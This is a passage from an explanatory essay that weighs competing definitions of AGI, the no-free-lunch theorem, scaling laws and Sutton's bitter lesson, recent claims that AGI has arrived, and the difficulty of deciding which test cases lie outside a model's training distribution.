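LeCun argues that human brains contain strong assumptions of this kind. In an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he asks listeners to imagine cutting a person's optic nerve and inserting a device that scrambles its roughly one million fibres, always in the same way. The brain would receive the same information, but neighbouring points in a scene would arrive at distant places in the visual cortex. LeCun is sure that the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the device had been there since infancy, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours. A learner without this preference for neighbours would do equally well with either arrangement, but it would have to learn from data what is built into the visual cortex. Nobody has done this experiment, so LeCun's claim is a prediction.

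He also counts the tasks a visual system might have to learn. With n inputs that can each be on or off, there are 2^n patterns and 2^(2^n) labelings, or ways to sort the patterns into two classes. The mushrooms have two such features, which gives four patterns and 16 labelings. A million nerve fibres give 2^(2^1,000,000) labelings, and a brain could compute only a minute fraction of them. In the interview LeCun gives the number of labelings as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns. The correct figure is far larger, which strengthens his point.

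In LeCun's view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't imagine the tasks beyond them. He gives the example of a gas, which people describe by its pressure and temperature while ignoring the motion of each molecule. That motion could contain strong patterns that human brains can't perceive.

On the December podcast he used chess as another example, saying that people play it badly because they have too little memory to search through many possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, add that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player ever, is good only by human standards. Writing a program that can beat him is no longer difficult.

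### Generality relative to a range of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no system is AGI in itself. A system A can be AGI only relative to a family of tasks T, a probability distribution μ over those tasks, a measure of performance Π and a budget B for resources such as time, memory and examples. Majumdar writes this as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B) and sets nine conditions, including adapting to a task after limited practice and giving accurate estimates of one's own chances of success. The condition for breadth is

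P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, with task τ drawn from μ

For example, if θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the system must score at least 0.8 on 95% of the tasks it is likely to meet.

Majumdar shows that a system can count as AGI under one distribution and not under another. For the breadth condition, the proof needs only one task that the system does well and one that it does badly. The system passes if all the probability is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second. The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from including the distribution μ in the definition.

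Another theorem states that a system's lowest average score under any distribution equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar concludes from this that there can be no AGI independent of a distribution. However, a system that passes every task on a finite list passes under any weighting of those tasks, so a definition that needs a list of tasks does not always need weights. For example, the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues requires full marks on all ten abilities, so the weights do not affect whether a system meets it.

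The proofs do not support several of Majumdar's stronger claims:

- **Fragility.** Majumdar claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can end a system's generality. The proof adds a task that the system fails, and this task must have a probability greater than δ. If δ is 5%, a system that never failed before can tolerate a shift of 5%, and one that already fails 4% of the time can tolerate a shift of about 1%. Only a system exactly at the limit is vulnerable to arbitrarily small changes.
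- **Robustness.** The proof that no system can withstand every disturbance treats any loss of performance, on any share of tasks, as a violation. That is correct only if the permitted failure rate is zero.
- **Transfer.** A standard result limits the expected gap between performance on n practice tasks and on fresh ones to √(2I/n), where I measures how much the trained system depends on the particular tasks it practised. Majumdar infers that practice results are unreliable when I is small, but a small I makes the gap smaller and the results more reliable. The limit also applies only to fresh tasks from the same distribution.
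- **Testing.** Majumdar claims that no finite number of tests can settle whether a system qualifies under every distribution, but the last step of the proof does not follow. If a system fails 10% of tasks when the limit is 5%, the chance that it passes 100 random tasks in a row is about 0.003%. A fixed number of tests cannot reliably separate systems just inside the limit from those just outside it, but that is an ordinary margin of error.
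- **Certification.** Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide which systems are AGI. Rice's theorem covers programs that might run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems have limited budgets, so an examiner could run each one to its limit on a finite list of tasks. Even if the argument worked, it would rule out only a method that is correct for every system, and an examiner could still reach a correct verdict on a particular one.

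Majumdar also calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors". This is a fair criticism of forecasts that specify no tasks, but it does not apply to Khoja's, which was about scores on the Hendrycks definition.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with a different goal. They say a good definition must describe something possible in theory, be general if it claims to be, and give researchers a way to measure progress. In their view, each of the main definitions of AGI fails at least one of these criteria.

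| Definition | Criterion it fails | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Feasible | No finite system can do well in every computable environment |
| Levels of AGI | Feasible | No finite system can perform so many tasks without adapting to them |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Chollet | Consistent | He himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
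| OpenAI's charter | Assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

The objections about consistency mostly concern the word "general". Hendrycks and colleagues could keep their test and avoid this objection by calling their target "human-level breadth". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name matters because believing that human intelligence is general leads researchers to aim at imitating people, which they consider too narrow a goal. This may be a good reason to choose another goal, but it does not make a test of human-level breadth incoherent.

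They argue that general intelligence is infeasible, using the no-free-lunch theorem and an argument about energy. A system that divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. The energy argument assumes that every task needs its own share, but one solution can work for many tasks. The engineer's adding model, for example, needs only one procedure for carrying digits to solve infinitely many sums.

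Goldfeder and colleagues have better evidence that specialisation helps when capacity is limited. Training a network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them because the tasks compete for the same weights, an effect called negative transfer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, made its large gains with a design and training aimed at that problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one AI could both predict protein structures and fold laundry as well as two specialists. They allow an exception for a system that sends each task to a specialised part of itself, as some large networks already do. But such a system could still satisfy a definition of AGI based on performance.

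Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills rather than by testing it on an endless list of existing ones. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but reject his use of human intelligence as the benchmark. They expect progress to come from models that learn from unlabelled data and simulate the world in order to plan, though their definition does not require any particular design.

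The no-free-lunch theorem is about learning, so it applies to this proposal too. Averaged over all possible tasks, no system learns new ones faster than any other. SAI avoids this problem by covering only tasks that people can do or that have "utility". Definitions based on human abilities avoid it through a similar restriction. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "utility", though they mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities. Different choices could produce different rankings of systems.

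Speed also needs a unit, such as days or games played. A program that plays a million simulated games in a day may learn quickly by the first measure but slowly by the second. Chollet's formula would count all those games as experience and give the program a low score. Goldfeder and colleagues write about both the time and the efficiency of adaptation, and they recommend self-play and large-scale simulation as ways to surpass people. If speed is measured in days, a system could qualify as SAI through brute-force scaling, provided it could repeat the process quickly for each new task.

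### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, responded on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, he accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise somewhat in the distribution it is learning. But he argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In his view, human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program.

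Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of what a Turing machine could compute. Another problem with Hassabis's argument is that an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. The difficult part is finding the right program from limited evidence, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to that problem.

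His reply about chess is stronger. He accepts that Carlsen does not play perfectly, but finds it remarkable that people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Evolution could not have prepared people specifically for any of these, so the inventions suggest that human learning extends well beyond the conditions that shaped it, even if it covers only a small part of what is computable.

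Legg and Hutter now use a narrower standard for AGI than universal intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the term for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Universal intelligence covers all computable tasks. For anyone who finds that too broad, the paper suggests restricting it to tasks of current and future human interest, or giving those tasks more weight. A strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

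Genewein and colleagues also qualify the case for specialists. A more specialised learning method may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but as the set becomes broader, AIXI eventually does better if both have the same training data. Since nobody can build AIXI, engineers can't use this result to decide whether a general learner or a collection of specialists would do better on the range of tasks people care about.

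### The structure that real tasks share

The uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorem describes the world poorly. Almost all the labelings it includes look like coin tosses. With 1,000 inputs, for example, fewer than one labeling in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list of labels, because there are too few short descriptions. If a coin toss had decided whether each kind of mushroom was poisonous, no person or machine could predict the next one. But real mushrooms that look alike often belong to the same species and contain the same toxins.

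*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues that one general bias towards simplicity can work in every domain of interest. Lattimore and Hutter describe an algorithm that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, performs well on all problems with enough structure to be compressible. This challenges the common view that a successful learner needs specific knowledge of each domain. The bias towards simplicity is still an assumption, and what counts as simple depends on the choice of language, but the same assumption can help with many different tasks.

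The version of the theorem that Goldfeder and colleagues cite, published by Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, concerns optimisation, the search for the best of many options. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain when all search methods are equally good on average. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, this happens only when the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that it contains every version of each problem with the scores shuffled among the options. If the task were to find the highest point on a map, the set would have to include, for each real landscape, every map with the same heights rearranged. Walking uphill often helps on real hills, but it is useless on nearly all of those maps. Igel and Toussaint report that sets of this kind are a negligible share of all possible sets, and that problems of practical interest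 are unlikely to form one.

The theorem therefore does not rule out a system that can learn the whole range of human tasks. Shared structure does not guarantee that such a system can be built, however, because learning one task can interfere with another, an effect called negative transfer. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether a single learner can cover that range, and they would first have to specify the tasks.

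Researchers can compare how quickly systems adapt without agreeing that any system is general. Suppose two models that add numbers have never seen base eight, and one learns it from 20 worked sums while the other needs 2,000. LeCun and Hassabis could agree that the first model learned this task from fewer examples. To claim that it learns faster in general, they would again have to say which tasks they meant.

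## The view that scale is enough

The no-free-lunch theorem leaves open whether one system could learn the whole range of human tasks. Some researchers and executives think today's methods will produce such a system if developers keep adding computation and data, and a few think these methods already have. Supporters of this view often cite a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

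### The bitter lesson and the scaling laws

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. His main reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can improve a program only by building in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and a simpler method that can use more computation eventually performs better.

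In chess, deep search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. The same happened 20 years later in Go, where programs also learned through self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks search and learning can keep improving with computation indefinitely. He advises researchers not to build in ideas about space, objects or other agents, which closely resemble the core knowledge on Chollet's list. Chollet uses that list to make tests fair, not to design machines, so their positions do not directly conflict.

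Sutton's cases show how a program can gain skill at a task that researchers have already chosen. They are weaker evidence about generality, since a program that wins at Go by search and self-play can't do anything else.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put numbers on the benefits of scale for language models. They found that the average error in predicting text fell smoothly as computation C increased, roughly following a power law:

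L(C) = (C₀/C)^α

Here C₀ and α are constants estimated from experiments. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation lowers the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. Developers can use regularities like this to estimate how much a larger model will lower the error before paying to train it, but not to predict which abilities the lower error will bring.

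A smooth fall in a model's error rate can look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, cites this explanation by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability q, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability q⁵, which is 3% when q is 0.5, 59% when q is 0.9 and 95% when q is 0.99. As q rises, the model's score jumps on a test that accepts only perfect answers but improves steadily on one that gives partial credit. Models may therefore be slowly learning a task on which they still score zero.

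### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton is sceptical of language models, although others use his essay to justify scaling them up. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said that these models use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, and that the supply of text limits them. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson.

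In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called large language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He also said that his essay argued for algorithms that improve with computation, not against sophisticated algorithms. The essay therefore doesn't endorse brute-force scaling, which leaves the learning method unchanged. Sutton has a commercial interest in an alternative to such scaling, since he and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

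Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then train it on experience. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. A pretrained model succeeds some of the time, whereas a system that acts at random might never succeed. Patel cited models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after this kind of training.

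Sutton accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice researchers who do so have always become locked into it. He also considered mathematics a special case because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of physical actions from the world. His historical claim rests on a few cases, and the later success of reinforcement learning on top of language models counts against it, at least in mathematics and programming.

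### From prediction to rules

Patel also argued that a model would have to build a model of the world to reproduce trillions of fragments of internet text. This is a version of a more general argument, which has four steps:

1. Pretraining makes a model better at predicting a huge variety of text.
2. Better prediction amounts to better compression.
3. A model can compress such varied text well only by finding the rules that produced it.
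4. Those rules also apply to cases that were not in the text.

The second step follows from information theory. If a model assigns probability p to an item, a standard coding method can store it in about −log₂ p bits. Pretraining lowers the average of −log p, so it also shortens the compressed text.

The adding model shows how much space a rule can save. The sum of two numbers of up to five digits has 199,999 possible values. A model that assigns them equal probability needs 17.6 bits to record each answer, or about 2.2 megabytes for the engineer's million sums. A model that can add gives the right answer a probability close to 1, so it needs almost no bits per answer, apart from the space needed to store the procedure once. Memorising the answers would not compress the data as much, because the stored answers also take up space, and it would not help a model predict examples it had never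 seen.

The third step is the one that needs evidence. To predict fresh text well, a model must have found some regularities, but these may not be the rules that produced the text. For example, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. A model that has learned only this saves 3.3 of the 17.6 bits but can't add. Even perfect compression doesn't show which rule a model has learned, because plain addition and the rule that stops at five digits fit the engineer's sums equally well. More varied training data would distinguish the two rules only if it included longer sums. Experiments in which researchers control the training data can show which kind of rule models tend to learn.

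As evidence from ordinary use, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig report that large models can translate between pairs of languages for which the training data contain no example translations. This suggests that the models have learned something the languages share, although it is hard to be sure that so much text contains no examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also point out that a neural network can learn to approximate any computable function from examples of its inputs and outputs. This means a network can represent the right rule, but it does not guarantee that the network will find that rule from limited examples.

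Sutton rejects the argument for a different reason. He told Patel that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel replied that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton does not count the answer as a real prediction, because the model does not adjust when the user responds differently. Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence, set a lower standard, which a model with fixed weights could meet. A reader's comment on Daily Nous quotes their view that a world model needs only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed.

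Sutton's distinction is also less sharp than he suggests, since much text describes events. To predict the next line of a laboratory report, a model may have to predict the result of the experiment. But text covers only what people chose to write down, which leaves out most of what a robot would need to know about the friction in its own motors.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, claimed in 2023 that the AI models of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was slow and unreliable. They think general intelligence should be scored on several dimensions, and said the models were general in their topics, tasks, languages, types of input and output, and ability to follow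 new instructions.

The last of these matters most to their definition. In their view, a narrow system performs tasks its engineers chose and trained it for, while a general one can also perform tasks its designers never envisioned. In-context learning makes this possible by extending a model's range from tasks in its training data to any task someone can describe. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "fast" and "slow".

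Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition relies on generalisation, but it is less demanding than Chollet's. A task that a model was not explicitly trained to do may still be common in its training data, as writing poems and summaries is. The equiantonym task is better evidence of generalisation because the word is new, though it combines two familiar ideas. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also reject any requirement that a system be built in a particular way. If a system passes a test but does not seem intelligent, they would change the test.

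They recognised that a good exam result means less for a model than for a person. Someone who passes a law exam can usually handle many related questions, whereas developers often tune a model to the kinds of question on the test. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, called their claim the latest in a long line of premature announcements, going back to Marvin Minsky's reported belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

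In 2026 Agüera y Arcas made a stronger claim, telling Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase adapts a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it can be used to solve every other problem in the class. Nobody has proved anything similar about language, and the claim fits people poorly. Musser notes that some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in language models, and that a model with language can use other programs for tasks it does poorly. His claim is therefore about what these models can do once they have language, and only tests on unfamiliar tasks can show how far those abilities extend.

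Chen and colleagues published their comment in February 2026. According to comments on Daily Nous, they start from an informal definition of general intelligence as a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Erika Johnson writes for their university that they look for breadth across domains and depth within each. They sort the evidence into three levels. The first is passing as human in conversation, which GPT-4.5 did 73% of the time in a 2025 experiment. The second is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because few humans achieve it. They conclude that current models have reached the first two levels.

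Their definition is based on breadth and explicitly leaves out efficiency. They infer general intelligence from behaviour, as people do with one another. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects on Daily Nous that the same behaviour can justify different conclusions about a human and a machine, because the observer knows how each came to produce it. Olympiad problems, for example, are new each year but of a familiar type, and a model may have been trained on far more problems of that type than any student has practised. Bergen, one of the four, acknowledges that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

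Other critics question how the comment uses its terms. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that the comment defines general intelligence by human abilities, yet calls it "anthropocentric bias" to require those that involve a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The distinction matters under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which excludes broadly capable systems that learn slowly.

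The statements that followed GPT-6 Astra in September were less precise. Brockman told Stratechery that he had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that the term had turned out to be "blurry". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang used the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it words that definition differently from the charter, as systems generally smarter than humans. The report also conflicts with the AGI Society's finding that Huang named no definition.

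Huang's announcement on 6 September contained no definition either. In March he had defined AGI on a podcast as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that he didn't mention this standard in September. Gil Luria, an analyst she interviewed, called the idea hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds such a company. Even then, a single success would be weak evidence of how the system handles other kinds of task. TechSpot (2026) reports that on an earnings call Huang had also dismissed AGI as a milestone, saying that it had already arrived for certain tasks. By most definitions, a system limited to certain tasks is narrow. Huang's company sold the chips that trained Astra and, according to The Next Web, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These financial interests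 don't make his claim false, but nobody can check it without a definition.

### Training for nearly every task

A developer can accept that models often fail outside their training distribution and still expect scaling to be enough. Those failures would matter little if training covered almost every task people care about. The host of the Sequoia Capital interview put this case to Sutton and Javed. She argued that developers can generate an unlimited number of synthetic worlds, and that some self-driving car companies already train mainly in simulation before adapting their systems to real roads.

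Suppose 99% of the tasks a system receives lie within its training distribution, and it succeeds at 95% of those but only 10% of the rest. Its overall success rate is

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 94%

If it handled unfamiliar tasks as well as familiar ones, the rate would rise by less than one percentage point, to 95%, and a customer who cared only about the average would barely notice.

The argument is weaker for long projects. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being unfamiliar, about 63% of 100-step projects (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) would take the system outside its training distribution at least once, and an error at that point could spoil the rest of the work.

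Sutton and Javed reply with the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents, each with its own mind. A simulation is simpler than the world, so a system trained in one will eventually meet something the simulation's designers left out. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Experts would have to work out what training data it needed before anyone could generate the data, whereas a drone that learned from experience could practise by flying. He adds that the self-driving companies relied on engineers to notice and correct differences between their simulations and real roads.

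Developers may be able to automate some of this work. OpenAI told Axios that Astra was its first model whose training relied on other models for a significant part of the supervision. This does not show that models can also discover what another model needs to practise.

The big world hypothesis implies that training can never include every situation, but a system may still succeed in the situations that training leaves out. How much the missing situations matter depends on whether models learn rules that extend to them. The argument from prediction depends on the same uncertain step.

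New software, new laws and the habits of a new employer also create tasks after training ends. A developer can retrain the model to cover them, but until then the model has to learn them from its input or its notes. A model that can't do this depends on its developer to adapt. It might still satisfy a definition based on economic output, but it would not meet the standard of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who argue that a system trained on many tasks still has only narrow intelligence if it is confined to tasks its engineers envisioned.

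### Which recent gains count as scaling

Several kinds of change contributed to the gains of 2025 and 2026. Some were clearly brute-force scaling, such as the larger training runs, including Astra's. But Brockman told Stratechery that much of the computation went into safety and alignment, so the number of chips does not show how much computation was used to make the model more capable.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Its introduction changed the learning method, because the model began to learn from the results of its own attempts as well as from text. After that, adding more tasks and attempts was brute-force scaling. Giving a model more time to search for an answer also counts as scaling, but teaching it to reason at length was a new use of reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained this way, in September 2024, so many of the later gains may have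 come from scaling a method that was new when the period began.

Memory management is a different kind of change. Brockman said that two years earlier, people at OpenAI would have expected AI to need extremely long inputs to remember what it was doing, but shorter inputs and a scratchpad for notes had worked "unreasonably far". Improving a scratchpad adds no parameters, training data or training tasks, and need not add search. The harness that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also left its weights unchanged, so the gain from the harness was not brute-force scaling, although a weaker model might not have benefited as much.

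Brockman also described a small example of the bitter lesson inside OpenAI. During the year, its staff had carefully written instructions to show its models the right way to do various jobs. He said several of these instructions now make Astra perform worse, which he attributed to its ability to generalise and find better methods. He gave no measurements, and the instructions may only have compensated for weaknesses that Astra does not have.

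Most of these gains support Sutton's bitter lesson in its broad sense, because reinforcement learning and search are general methods that improve with computation. They provide less support for the narrower claim that larger next-word predictors would have been enough. Earlier in 2026, Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models could go was settled, and that they would lead to AGI. But he also told Stratechery that progress looks exponential only from a distance, and that close up it consists of paradigm shifts.

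To measure how much each change contributed, a laboratory would have to train one model with the old method and more computation, and another with the new method and the old amount of computation. OpenAI has not published such a comparison for Astra. ARC Prize could isolate the effect of the harness by running the same model in two different harnesses, but outsiders have no equivalent way to isolate the effects of training.

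## What counts as outside the training distribution

Chollet's definition and that of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig both require a general system to cope with tasks its training did not cover. To apply them, an examiner has to say where the training distribution ends. Even for the engineer's adding model, where the engineer knows exactly how the pairs were drawn, the answer depends on how one groups the cases. Under the even draw, every pair has one chance in ten billion, so 3 + 4 is as likely as 48,213 + 90,577. Single-digit sums are rare only as a group, and someone who grouped sums by their last digits would find nothing unusual about 3 + 4.

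### Interpolation and the convex hull

Geometry offers a way to draw the boundary without grouping anything. Treat each input as a point, with one coordinate for every number that describes it, so that a grey image of 100 pixels is a point in 100 dimensions. The convex hull of the training points x₁, x₂, … is the set of all their weighted averages:

Hull = {Σ λᵢxᵢ : λᵢ ≥ 0, Σ λᵢ = 1}

In two dimensions, the convex hull of the training data is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A model interpolates when a new input falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside. Many researchers assumed that neural networks succeed because they interpolate, and that they do worse when they extrapolate.

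Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that by this definition interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions. A point lies outside the hull if it is further out than every training point in even one direction, and each extra dimension adds directions. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N others approaches 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and 0 if N is below it. Because the theorem describes a limit, the threshold for any particular d is only a rough guide. For 100 dimensions, it is about 11 trillion points. The CIFAR dataset has 50,000 training images, each a small colour image made up of 3,072 values, and for 3,072 dimensions the threshold is a number with 459 digits.

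Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images, using both raw pixels and the 512 numbers that a trained network uses internally to represent an image. For ImageNet, which has about a million training images, 90% of the test images were inside the hull when they used 10 of those 512 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

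These networks classify new images well, although nearly all of the images lie outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that a point's position relative to the hull does not indicate how well a model will generalise. The result undermines the claim that neural networks can only interpolate. But extrapolation in this sense can be as simple as recognising a new photograph of a cat, so it is not evidence of the ability that Chollet wants to measure.

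*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) objects that images have far fewer real degrees of freedom than pixels, since they often lie on a lower-dimensional surface, called a manifold, within the space of pixels. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They placed points along a single curve that bends through many dimensions and found that new points on the curve still usually fell outside the hull. Whether a new point falls outside depends on the number of dimensions the curve bends through, not the number needed to locate a point along it.

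Data on a circle illustrate why both sides are partly right. If all the training points lie on a circle, every new point on it falls outside their hull, because the hull is a polygon inside the circle. But each new point also lies between two neighbouring training points along the circle, and in that sense it is interpolation. To use this second sense, an examiner has to know that the data lie on a circle and measure position along it. Nobody has an equivalent description of how photographs are arranged, and a different description would put the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation somewhere else.

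### One sum, several descriptions

The adding model has only two inputs, so its million training pairs are points in a square, and their hull fills almost all of that square. The sum 41,726 + 10,052 lies well inside the hull, even if the engineer removed every pair with a 7 in the hundreds place to test new combinations. The sum 3 + 4 almost certainly lies outside the hull, because hardly any training points fall so close to the corner.

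Now suppose the engineer describes each number by its digits, with a separate coordinate for each digit in each place. The coordinate for "7 in the hundreds place" is 1 if the number has that digit there and 0 if not. Two five-digit numbers need 100 such coordinates, so every pair is a corner of a 100-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube is a weighted average of the others, so every pair that was not in the training data now counts as extrapolation, even though the sums are the same as before.

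A third way to describe a sum is by the procedure it requires. A sum with a digit in a new place may be unlike any string of characters in the training data, but the procedure, column addition, is completely familiar. Conversely, adding a pair of numbers that the model has already seen becomes a new task in base eight.

Whether an answer counts as out-of-distribution depends on how the task is described, so critics and defenders of language models can disagree about the same answer. A critic who describes tasks broadly, as "competition algebra" for example, will find nearly all of them in the training data, while a defender who describes them by their exact wording will find that nearly all are new. The most useful description would be the one the model relies on, since a seven-digit sum is a new kind of problem only for a model whose addition rule is limited to five digit positions. But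 an examiner usually can't tell which rule a model has learned without testing it on cases where the possible rules give different answers.

### How often a concept appears

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) counted what was in the training data instead of asking whether a case was inside or outside it. The study covered 34 models that connect images with text. Ten were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images to their captions and classifies a photograph by picking the closest match from phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish". The other 24 generate images from text. Developers call such models "zero-shot" when they handle a category without special training on it, which suggests that the category is new to them.

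Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, including objects, scenes and activities such as brushing teeth. They counted how often each concept occurred in five training datasets of 3 million to 400 million image–caption pairs. They searched the captions with a program, tagged the images with a separate model, and counted a pair only if the concept appeared in both. Requiring both mattered because in 5–36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the image and its caption had no concept in common.

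The models did better on concepts that occurred more often, and the relationship was roughly

performance = a + b · log₁₀(number of occurrences)

Every tenfold increase in occurrences therefore adds the same amount, b, to performance. If b were ten percentage points, a concept with 1,000 examples would need 10,000 for a gain of ten points and a million for a gain of thirty. The pattern held for different architectures, datasets and measures of success, though in some cases performance dipped slightly for the most common concepts.

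The pattern could have arisen because common concepts are also likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a dataset of 200 million and analysed models trained on the rest. Performance fell substantially, but frequency still predicted which concepts the models handled well. Frequency also predicted this for models trained on 30 million synthetic image–caption pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

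The paper also introduces a test of 130,000 images covering 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. On this test, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Some of that gap may reflect difficulty rather than rarity, since small brown snakes are hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples. The gap also narrowed among larger models, where each additional point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts. This gives some support to the view that scale will solve the problem.

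The study shows that much of what developers called zero-shot success involved concepts the models had often seen in training. It does not show that the models only memorised, because the test images were new. In Chollet's terms, the models had local generalisation, while "zero-shot" implied something broader. Udandarao and colleagues note that earlier studies by Kandpal and by Razeghi had linked training frequency to language models' performance on factual questions and numerical reasoning. A study by Parashar and colleagues from about the same time as theirs also supported the finding for rare concepts in CLIP.

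If performance rises smoothly with frequency in the training data, the training distribution has no sharp boundary, and it makes more sense to ask how rare a case is than whether it falls inside. Measuring rarity still requires deciding what to count. Dogs and accordions may each be common in the data while a dog playing an accordion is not, and counting single concepts would miss the difference.

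### Why outsiders cannot check

Udandarao and colleagues could count concepts because the five datasets were public. Some of the CLIP models in their rare-concept test were trained on private datasets, and for those they could only observe that performance also fell. Outsiders are in the same position with the leading language models, whose developers do not publish their training data. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has an index that scores models partly on what their developers disclose about training data and methods. Such disclosure would let an examiner search the training data for a test question, but the examiner would still have to decide what counts as a match.

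An exact copy of a test question is the easiest kind of contamination to find. A search for the original wording would miss a translation, a paraphrase or a forum post that explains the solution, any of which could help a model just as much.

Synthetic practice tasks are harder still to deal with. If a developer has trained a model on machine-made imitations of a test, as in the card-sorting example, even a perfect search of the training data would find none of the test's questions.

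### Secret, recent and altered questions

Examiners have three main ways to make novelty more likely, but none guarantees it. The most common is to keep the questions secret. This prevents a developer from training on them, but not from training on others of the same kind. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the examiner has to send it the questions and trust the developer not to keep them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions and the marking for errors.

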